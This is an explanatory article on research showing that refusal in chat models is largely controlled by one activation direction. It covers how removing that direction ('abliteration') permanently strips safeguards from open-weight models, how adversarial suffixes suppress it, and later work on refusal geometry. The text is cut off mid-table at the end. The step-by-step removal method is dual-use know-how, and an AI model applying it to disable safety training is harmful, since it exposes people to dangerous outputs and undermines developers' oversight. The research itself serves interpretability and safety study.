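# The refusal direction in language models, the removal of safeguards, and the sharing of safety research

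## Refusal training, open weights and directions inside a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained to refuse requests that they treat as harmful. In April 2024, a small group working with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that refusal depends largely on one direction among the numbers a model computes while answering. A fuller paper covering 13 chat models, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), followed in June. The group also described how to use the finding to permanently remove refusal from a model that anyone can download. Other people soon adapted the method and shared the altered models online, and the practice became known as "abliteration". By July 2026, one hosting site carried more than 6,500 models labelled as lacking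 safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Arditi and colleagues published their safety research in the ordinary way. Rival developers and foreign states can read such papers too, which raises the question of whether publishing was right and whether it would be right for the next such finding. In the original post, the researchers considered only their own decision, and judged that publication added no new risk. Whether they were right depends partly on what refusal is and where it is located in a model.

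### How a model comes to refuse

A language model starts as a base model, which its developer trains to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The base model is good at continuing documents. When given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because real documents do both.

A second round of training, called fine-tuning, turns this into a chat model. It uses a smaller set of examples, written as conversations in which an assistant follows most instructions and refuses some. Much of the training signal comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the principal method, annotators rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate well. Large companies employ "legions of workers" to instruct models when and how to refuse,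 according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that the company released for download, says that OpenAI taught them to refuse after the main training run. At the same stage, it taught them to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal.

The resulting boundary is fuzzy. Some harmful requests get through, and users complain about refusals of innocent ones.

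Refusal training leaves most of what the model learned earlier intact. A chat model that declines to discuss a dangerous pathogen was usually trained on the same virology papers as its base model. Earlier work by Jain and colleagues describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that persist and that a little more fine-tuning can revive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative, a model that never acquired the knowledge. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after screening the text for biology that could bear on weapons. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the finished models on the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards added after the main training run had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning,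 sometimes within dozens. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and filtering caused no visible loss on unrelated tasks.

Filtering training data also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Results also vary with the implementation, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. The same survey finds that filtering seems durable for whole fields of science but does much less for simple propensities, including refusing harmful requests. Refusal is therefore better thought of as a disposition than as a gap in knowledge. Removing it gives access to the knowledge the model already contains, which may be a great deal or very little.

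### What open weights allow

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 61 gigabytes, and it runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

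Someone using a hosted model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Some developers also let users fine-tune a hosted model. Researchers have shown that this can weaken the model's safety training, but the developer can monitor the process and refuse the job. A person who has the weights can record every intermediate number while the model runs, change any parameter, fine-tune on any examples and share the altered copy, all without anyone's approval.

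A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found it excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and the company reverted to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but doesn't stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere.

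The same access has large benefits, including the refusal research itself. Arditi and colleagues could read and alter the internals of the 13 models they studied only because the developers had released the weights. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and let a small team adapt a model to a language that the big companies neglect.

A safeguard here means any measure against misuse of a model. Refusal is a model-level safeguard, which means it is stored in the weights and copied with them. System-level safeguards are separate from the weights, and whoever hosts the model runs them. These are filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use, and checks on account holders.

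DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model R1, has measured how much the second kind contributes. On its own service, software checks each user's query against a list of sensitive terms. Flagged conversations go to a second model, along with a set of written standards. If that model finds a violation, the service retracts the answer. The safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results with and without this system on 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, asked both plainly and with jailbreak wording.

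| R1 configuration | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Refusals, plain | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| With DeepSeek's hosted controls | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

Both rows describe the same weights. DeepSeek wrote the questions and chose the judge (a version of GPT-4o), so the exact levels are less reliable than the gap between the rows, which is very large under jailbreaking. One drawback of the controls is that the service refuses more than a quarter of the plain questions. R1 on its own seldom refused them. It mostly gave cautious answers, which DeepSeek counted as safe, so a model can behave safely without refusing.

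The first row applies to a person who runs R1 on their own hardware. DeepSeek advises companies that build services on the model to install similar controls, and OpenAI gives similar advice about gpt-oss. But private users host the model themselves, so they can leave off any filter the developer ships with the weights. The model also works without an internet connection, so the company cannot see what anyone asks it, as Michigan Public notes. The only safeguards left in a private copy are those built into the weights. For most models that largely means refusal, so an easy way to remove refusal matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

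### Activations and the residual stream

Locating refusal in a model's weights requires a basic understanding of what the model computes. gpt-oss-120b represents each token in a conversation as a list of 2,880 numbers. The list starts as a fixed entry for that token and then passes through 36 layers. The list at a given layer is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and a second block, often called the MLP, processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving out some normalisation, and writing $x^{(l)}$ for a token's activation at the start of layer $l$:

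$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate. Layer 30 can still read what layer 10 added, unless a layer in between cancels it.

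The 2,880 slots in the residual stream need not mean anything individually. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So there is little reason to expect a single slot, such as slot 1,407, to represent politeness. If the residual stream has legible contents, a better place to look for them is along directions, each of which mixes many slots in fixed proportions. If we picture the activation as a point in space and a direction as an arrow, the projection is a single number that measures how far the point lies along the arrow.

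### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store many concepts in this form. Sentiment, the difference between praise and complaint, makes a good example because everyone knows what it is and the experiments are simple. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote miniature film reviews from a template, varying only the adjective and the verb. They averaged a model's activations over the positive adjectives, did the same for the negative ones, and subtracted:

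$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{negative})$$

The direction $r$ points from complaint towards praise. Four other methods of finding a sentiment direction, some much more complex, gave directions close to $r$, with cosine similarities of 0.83 or more (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). A random direction had a similarity under 0.01. A direction fitted to just 60 English adjectives also seemed, by eye, to pick out the cheerful and gloomy words in the opening of a French *Harry Potter*.

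These findings are correlational, and a direction can track a concept that the model doesn't use, so Tigges and colleagues also intervened in the computation. As they added more of the negative direction while a model continued a glowing review, the continuation became steadily more hostile but stayed fairly coherent. They also tried ablation, which means removing a component of a model's computation to see what depends on it. When they removed only the part of each activation that lay along the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones in a standard set of real film reviews. Removing it at commas alone accounted for nearly half of that loss. The model had apparently been collecting the sentiment of each clause at the punctuation mark that ended it.

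The experiments also show that a single direction may not capture a whole concept. In one test, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment, swapped only their positions along the direction, and checked whether the model's sentiment judgement flipped. A direction optimised for the purpose flipped it every time on the template reviews, but only 53.5% of the time on real reviews. On real reviews, the plain difference of averages flipped it 17.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues later applied the plain difference of averages to refusal, so the sentiment results give some reason to expect that a direction found this way captures refusal only partly.

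Researchers have since found directions for truth, humour, topic and various behavioural tendencies. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extends the search to emotions in open models, and one of the related studies it cites found some nonlinear structure alongside the directions. The hypothesis has held up well as a guide to where to look, but that does not show that every concept in a model is represented as a direction.

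### Why this counts as safety research

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Elhage and colleagues give a safety motive for this work, which is that developers still discover unknown abilities and problem behaviours in large models years after training them. Testing from the outside covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Elhage and colleagues compare their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. With that kind of understanding, researchers could explain present safety problems more systematically, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of future models. For instance, a developer might check for signs of deception directly, without waiting for a test that happens to provoke it.

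Tools for reading a model's internals have seen little use in production systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report adds that nobody has shown them to be competitive with other kinds of evaluation, and that experts disagree considerably about their promise. It also describes a proof of concept in which such tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviours, and notes that Anthropic began examining its models' internals in 2025 for signs that they recognise their situation.

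The refusal project came out of this programme. Arditi and colleagues first tried to find the "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that produce a refusal. They got a rough outline but learned little from it, so they turned to a higher level of analysis and looked for a direction. They presented what they found as evidence that looking inside models can be practically useful. They hoped that showing how brittle safety fine-tuning is would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models and push others to develop sturdier methods, though people trying to remove refusal would start from the same result as developers trying to strengthen it.

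## What the 2024 experiments found

### From attention heads to a direction

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began looking for a refusal circuit before the 2024 project, in Berkeley's Supervised Program for Alignment Research, where Nina Rimsky mentored them. Their write-up, *Refusal mechanisms*, covers one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They wrote 32 requests that each asked how to make something and differed only in the object. Half of the objects were dangerous, and the rest were harmless things such as pies, sandwiches and teddy bears.

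They then used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, recorded its activations, and pasted some of them into the same model while it processed a harmless request, such as how to make a pie. If the model then refused, the pasted activations were enough to cause a refusal.

When the researchers doubled its strength, the output of six attention heads was enough to make the model refuse requests about fishing rods, poems and quilts. The model gave reasons for refusing, such as that the quilt might be for a drug lord. Its replies were still about quilts, so Arditi and Obeso inferred that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful.

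The reverse experiment failed. When Arditi and Obeso silenced the six heads during a harmful request, the model still refused strongly, so other parts of the network could also produce refusal. However, the six heads all wrote similar directions into the residual stream, and the researchers could suppress refusal by subtracting the average of those directions from the stream.

The work continued in the winter of 2023–24 in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, another mentoring scheme, under Neel Nanda with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. The aim was still to map the circuit. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda recalled that the single direction was a fallback idea that Arditi built from partial results. Nanda did not expect the paper to matter much because he already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions.

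The group hypothesized that many different harmful requests activate one intermediate feature, which then makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The forum post of 27 April 2024 reported early tests of both predictions. The paper followed on 17 June, and Arditi and colleagues presented it at the end of the year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

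### The mathematics of the direction

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen from Alibaba, Yi from 01.AI, Gemma from Google, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta. They ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different methods to teach them to refuse. Some relied mainly on example conversations, and others trained the models on people's preferences between answers. A result that held for all 13 would be unlikely to come from one company's training method.

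For each model, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on a set of harmless instructions from the average on a set of harmful ones. Tigges and colleagues had used the same difference in means for sentiment. Requests differ in many ways, such as topic, length and phrasing. Averaging over many requests cancels most of these differences and leaves whatever consistently separates the two sets.

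As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the activations average $(4, 5)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, we measure how far $x$ extends along $\hat{r}$ and subtract exactly that much:

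$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

For example, the activation $(5, 5)$ has a component along $\hat{r}$ of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. Subtracting $7\hat{r} = (4.2, 5.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. The part of the activation at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged.

The same operation turns both the harmful average $(4, 5)$ and the harmless average $(1, 1)$ into $(0.16, -0.12)$. The two averages always coincide after this removal because they differed only by $r$. The research group EleutherAI had already proved that removing the difference between the means is both necessary and sufficient for erasing all the information about a two-way distinction that a linear predictor could use. A nonlinear predictor might still recover the distinction from the shape or spread of the two clouds of points.

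Adding the direction, $(3, 4)$, to the harmless average, $(1, 1)$, gives the harmful average, $(4, 5)$. A harmless request at $(2, 0)$ moves to $(5, 4)$, where harmful requests usually lie, but keeps the same difference from the average.

An activation in the largest Llama 3 model tested has 8,192 numbers, so removing the refusal direction takes away only one dimension out of 8,192. Removal looks more drastic in a two-dimensional example, where it leaves only a line. With so many dimensions left, the model could plausibly lose one behaviour and keep nearly everything else.

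The subtraction gives a different direction at each layer. The group compared these candidates on a separate set of requests and kept one for each model, so "a single direction" means one per model, not one shared by all 13.

In the forum post, the group also checked the result without subtracting one mean from the other. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the harmful and harmless activations together. The top component alone separated the two sets, and beyond a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The group called this strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. However, the analysis shows only how activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, not whether that difference causes refusal.

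### Removal and addition as causal tests

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains. *What can we learn from inactivation studies*, a review centred on the auditory cortex, describes two complementary experiments. They silence a region to learn whether a behaviour depends on it, and stimulate it to learn whether its activity can drive the behaviour. In one of the review's examples, stimulating cells in a monkey's auditory cortex biased the animal's judgements of sounds towards the frequency those cells were tuned to.

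Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token while the models processed harmful requests, to test whether refusal depends on it. They also added the direction at one layer while the models processed harmless requests, to test whether it is enough to produce refusal.

The tests are separate because neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this with logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a behaviour occurs when either of two components is active, activating one is enough to produce it, but removing one has no effect because the other still works. If the behaviour needs both components, removing either stops it, but activating one alone does nothing. Real models contain both arrangements. Some also have backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables another head and then take over much of its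 work. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

The six heads in the earlier Llama 2 work fit the either-or pattern, since they were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Many components can write to the same direction, so turning off six heads still leaves others that can produce refusal. Removing the direction from the residual stream blocks the contributions of all these components at once, which is probably why the search for a direction succeeded while the search for a circuit stalled.

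A direction that passes both tests can reasonably be called necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is what "mediated" means in the paper's title. It may not be the only direction that matters, because if A triggers B and B triggers refusal, both A and B pass the tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, along with a large shared component. The 2024 result also applies only to the kinds of requests tested. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning about activation patching in general.

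### Refusal with and without the direction

The removal test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware, harassment, privacy violations and disinformation. The group gave each answer two scores. The refusal score was based on whether the answer contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The safety score was based on whether a separate classifier model from Meta detected harmful content in the answer.

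Each measure misses some cases that the other catches. The phrase check would count a removal as successful if the model dropped its stock apology but produced nonsense or nothing harmful. The classifier would label nonsense as safe. If both scores fall, the model has stopped refusing and is producing content that the classifier labels harmful.

Both scores fell together. The unaltered models refused nearly all of the 100 requests. With the direction removed, all 13 models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers instead.

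The addition test used 100 harmless, everyday requests. The models normally answered these, but mostly refused when the direction was added. The forum post gives some examples from Gemma 7B, chosen for fun. Asked to list five books about machine learning, the model refused, saying that it would be unethical to list them. Asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive and has no place in teaching. As in the quilt example, the model gave reasons that fit the subject of each request.

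The addition result is stronger evidence in the forum post than in the paper. For the post, the group chose each model's direction only by how well removing it suppressed refusal. Adding that direction also induced refusal, though the selection had not tested for this. For the paper, the group also screened out candidates that could not induce refusal, so the selection partly ensured the result.

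Arditi and colleagues also showed that a change to a model's weights can make the removal permanent.

The group tested these altered models on 159 harmful requests from a second benchmark, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places before the conversation. The prompt's effect differed greatly between model families. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the requests with its system prompt and 74.8% without it, while Llama 2 7B did so for only 22.6% with its prompt and 79.9% without it. The larger Llama 2 models, with the prompt, gave harmful answers to 6.9% (13B) and 4.4% (70B).

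The content of the prompts is a likely reason. Llama 2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's contains only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A model without the refusal direction can still follow instructions, including an instruction to be careful. If this is the reason, a model does not strictly need the direction to decline harmful requests. System prompts give open-weight models little protection, however, because whoever runs a private copy also chooses the prompt.

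### What the altered models could still do

Damaging a model badly enough would also stop it refusing. The claim that the group had found something specific to refusal therefore depends on the altered models still working. Arditi and colleagues ran them on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the percentages for Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the 13:

| Test | What it covers | Original | Altered |
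|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions across 57 subjects | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ARC | School science questions | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | 61.8 | 59.5 |

The first three differences are too small to mean much. Across the full set of models, nearly all scores on tests other than TruthfulQA stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original score, and the exceptions came from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Some altered models scored slightly higher than the originals, as one would expect if the differences were mostly noise.

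Unlike scores on the other benchmarks, TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Among the largest models of the five families, the fall ranged from 1.0 percentage points for Llama 2 to 3.5 for Yi. The falls are modest, but noise alone would have raised some scores.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test's questions are close to the kind that models refuse. Its categories include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where an altered model might accept a premise that a more cautious one would reject. They add that earlier researchers saw a similar fall in scores after removing safeguards by fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible, but the direction may also help accuracy more generally, for example by making the model more willing to contradict the user. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, removing the direction affects more than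 the refusal of harmful requests.

The tests also cover only a narrow range of a chat model's abilities. A high MMLU score shows that the model can still answer questions about chemistry and law, but it gives little evidence of whether the model keeps its judgement in a long conversation. The paper acknowledges that each of its measures of coherence is flawed in some way.

### How adversarial suffixes affect the direction

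The last experiment examined adversarial suffixes, which jailbreak a model without changing its weights. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search and often meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Researchers had known for about a year that these suffixes work, but not how they act inside the model.

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix that stopped Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in their set, from refusing many harmful requests. They measured how strongly the refusal direction appeared just before the model began its answer. It appeared strongly for harmful requests with no suffix, and adding a random suffix of the same length barely changed this. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen for harmless requests.

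The group then looked at the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. On a plain harmful request, these heads attended mainly to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix, and they wrote much less of the refusal direction into the residual stream. The suffix seems to work by drawing attention away from the harmful words, so that less of the refusal signal reaches the position where the model starts its reply.

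In a comment on the forum post, Arditi noted that the tokens of the harmful request should still register strongly along the direction, whether or not a suffix follows them. These models process text in order, so a suffix cannot alter the activations of earlier tokens. Arditi suggested that a host could therefore detect such attacks by scanning every position for the direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* summarises consistent earlier work by Zou and colleagues on another model. That model refused less often when suffixes were present, but their harmfulness directions still identified harmful requests accurately.

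The suffix study tested one suffix on one small model, and the paper says the results are not a full explanation. Other jailbreaks, such as those built on role-play or persuasion, may work differently.

### The limits of the evidence

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They showed that a direction with these effects exists in each of the 13 models, but did not try to find the best way to extract it. A better method might give a direction with fewer side effects. They also did not explain how a model computes the direction from a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

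The researchers also do not claim to know what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" is a convenience, and they write in the post that the direction may represent "harm", "danger" or something with no human name. In the experiment, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Because harmfulness and refusal varied together, the data make it difficult to tell whether the direction tracks that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it.

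A theorem from EleutherAI shows that steering can work even when researchers have misidentified the concept, so its success does not resolve the question. Suppose researchers label requests as harmful or harmless, but the model relies on another concept that is only correlated with those labels. As long as a linear reading of the model's concept predicts the labels better than a constant guess does, adding the difference in means will push that concept the right way. No other direction has a better worst-case guarantee, which helps explain why such a crude method works so well.

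A footnote in the group's forum post says that refusal develops exclusively during fine-tuning. Later in 2024, *Base LLMs refuse too* reported that base models can already refuse some requests, and that in two models the direction taken from the chat version also worked on the base version. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a tendency that the model picked up from ordinary text.

The group tested no proprietary models, whose activations outsiders cannot read, and warned that its results may not hold for such models or for larger ones in the future. Developers can examine their own models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Wes Gurnee (who also co-supervised the refusal project) and colleagues traced the internal steps of Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method follows chains of many small features and gave them satisfying insight into about a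 quarter of the prompts they tried. Because this is a different kind of study from the 2024 one, it does not settle whether a single direction controls refusal in Claude to the same extent.

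## Whether refusal is one direction, and what else removing it changes

Arditi and colleagues described the direction they found as necessary and sufficient for refusal, and wrote that removing it "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". Since then, other researchers have looked for further directions in newer models, studied what the original one represents, and tested altered models on a task that never provokes a refusal. Most of the 2024 measurements have held up, but there is less support for the idea that refusal is one separable thing.

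### Many directions that affect refusal

The 2024 method produced only one candidate direction for each layer and token position, so it could not show whether very different ones would have passed the same tests.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, defined a refusal direction by its effects. Removing it should stop a model from refusing harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely. They used an optimiser to search for directions that met these criteria in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

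It found whole regions of them, which the group calls cones. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are directions at right angles to each other, the cone they span contains every mixture of them in non-negative amounts:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

A cone built from two directions is the quarter-plane between them. To test a cone, the group drew 256 directions from it at random and measured how well each one controlled refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest directions in each sample controlled refusal less well, and this decline was faster in small models. Activations have 5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest, so the larger model may have more room for such cones.

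When two directions are at right angles, removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged, but only at the layer where the removal happens. When Wollschläger and colleagues paired the 2024 direction with another at right angles to it, removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer tested. Several directions met this stricter standard and still affected refusal much more than a random direction did, though each new search tended to find a weaker one. They also showed that text added to a request could suppress one of these directions, so it isn't just an artefact that ordinary input never affects.

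They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The measurements seem solid, but they don't establish this conclusion, as a toy example shows. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model refuses whenever their sum is 9 or more. Harmful requests lie at $(6, 6)$ and harmless ones at $(1, 1)$. Setting either number to zero lowers a harmful request's sum to 6, so the model answers. Adding 8 to either number raises a harmless request's sum to 10, so the model refuses. Each axis passes both of the 2024 tests, and so does every direction between them, which gives a two-dimensional cone. The axes are even independent in the strict sense, although refusal in this model depends only on one number, the sum.

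Real models are far messier than this example, but it shows that many directions can control refusal even when the decision depends on something close to a single quantity. The search may also have favoured similar directions, because the group optimised every direction towards the same sample answers, a limitation they acknowledge.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The 2024 data could not show whether the direction tracks harm or refusal, because the two nearly always occurred together. To distinguish them, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

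They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the request and the answer. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay close to other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they lay close to harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Apparently, the activations encode whether the request is harmful at the first position and whether the model is about to refuse at the second.

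The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are about 84 degrees apart. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether the request could cause harm and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

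| Request in the question | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The refusal direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever question it is answering. The bomb result is better evidence of this than the cake result, where "No" was already the right answer. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly" as the answer about the bomb. Instead, the model denied that making a bomb could cause harm.

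Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues find mostly refusal. The name "refusal direction" therefore seems accurate, though Arditi and colleagues could not have been sure of that. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. This would help explain why one direction controls refusal across so many kinds of request. A model may detect fraud and malware in different ways, then use a common step to produce the refusal.

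Research in 2026 has mostly found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the change accompanying refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studied six Qwen models that reason before answering. It found that harmfulness was readable throughout the reasoning, while the strong signal for refusal appeared at the start of the answer. *HARC* (2026) found that the angle between the two directions changes with depth.

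The two-step account may be right for many models but wrong in detail for some. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in gpt-oss, but found that refusal depended specifically on a representation of harm in only two of its four models. In a third, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

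### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline safe requests. They may say that a question is missing information, that they cannot play a sound file, or that they have no body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether these responses share a direction with safety refusals. They assembled 11 kinds of request from four public datasets, covering safety and policy, limits on what the model can do, unclear questions, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For each kind, they computed a difference in means in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

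In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between directions for different kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same kind had an average similarity above 0.95. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for unclear or impossible requests.

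The group then added each direction while the models processed 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal. At the strengths reported, 10 of the 11 directions made all three models refuse at least 88% of the prompts that called for it and at least 85% of the harmless ones. The remaining direction, from incomplete questions, worked in Gemma but barely changed Qwen's refusal rate.

Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since models that refuse nearly everything have nearly the same scores. But the group also tried weaker settings and found that wanted and unwanted refusals rose together for every direction, though somewhat more gradually for those unrelated to safety.

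The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the incomplete-question direction replied that it couldn't understand. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it explain that it was not a person. In Gemma, every refusal that direction induced cited the model's nature or abilities, but in Llama it most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

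The group used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. These are separate networks trained to break an activation into a small number of recognisable features. Some features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while a larger number, such as legal disclaimers, appeared in only one kind or a few. Combining the shared features in different proportions would give different directions with much the same effect.

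Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear, impossible or humanising requests. On a pool that combined all 11 kinds, however, removing the same direction ended only 14.1% of refusals in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. These low figures are hard to reconcile with the large drop in safety refusals, or with the 2024 paper.

### What remains of the 2024 claim

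Wollschläger and colleagues replicated the central experimental result, that one direction controls most refusals of plainly harmful requests. They used the 2024 method to compute the direction in their own set of seven models, then removed it. On the same benchmark of 100 harmful requests, an automated judge's score for harmful compliance rose from 2.9% to 79.7% in Llama 3 8B and from 0.3% to 79.1% in Gemma 2 9B, but reached only 53.1% in the smallest Qwen model.

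The refusal direction is not unique. Other directions pass the same tests, and the design of the 2024 study could not have ruled them out. The claim that refusal is one direction should also be limited to refusals on grounds of harm, since it does not cover everything a model declines to do.

The direction was not strictly necessary for refusal in the Llama 2 models, which gave few harmful answers without it as long as their default system prompt was in place. That prompt contains safety instructions, but analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that its wording does not fully explain the gap between Llama 2 and Qwen. The families may differ in how they respond to system-level instructions generally.

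The phrase "mediated by a single direction" fairly describes how an outsider can control refusal. It is an incomplete account of how the model produces refusal, because it leaves out the earlier recognition of harm and the variety of features that feed into the decision.

### Accuracy after removal

If refusal relies on features the model also uses elsewhere, removing it should worsen performance on other tasks. The 2024 tests showed little decline except on TruthfulQA. Wollschläger and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models. A 2026 forum post compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an altered version already in circulation. The table shows percentage scores before and after removal.

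| Model | Source of the measurement | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Arditi and colleagues | 79.9 → 79.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
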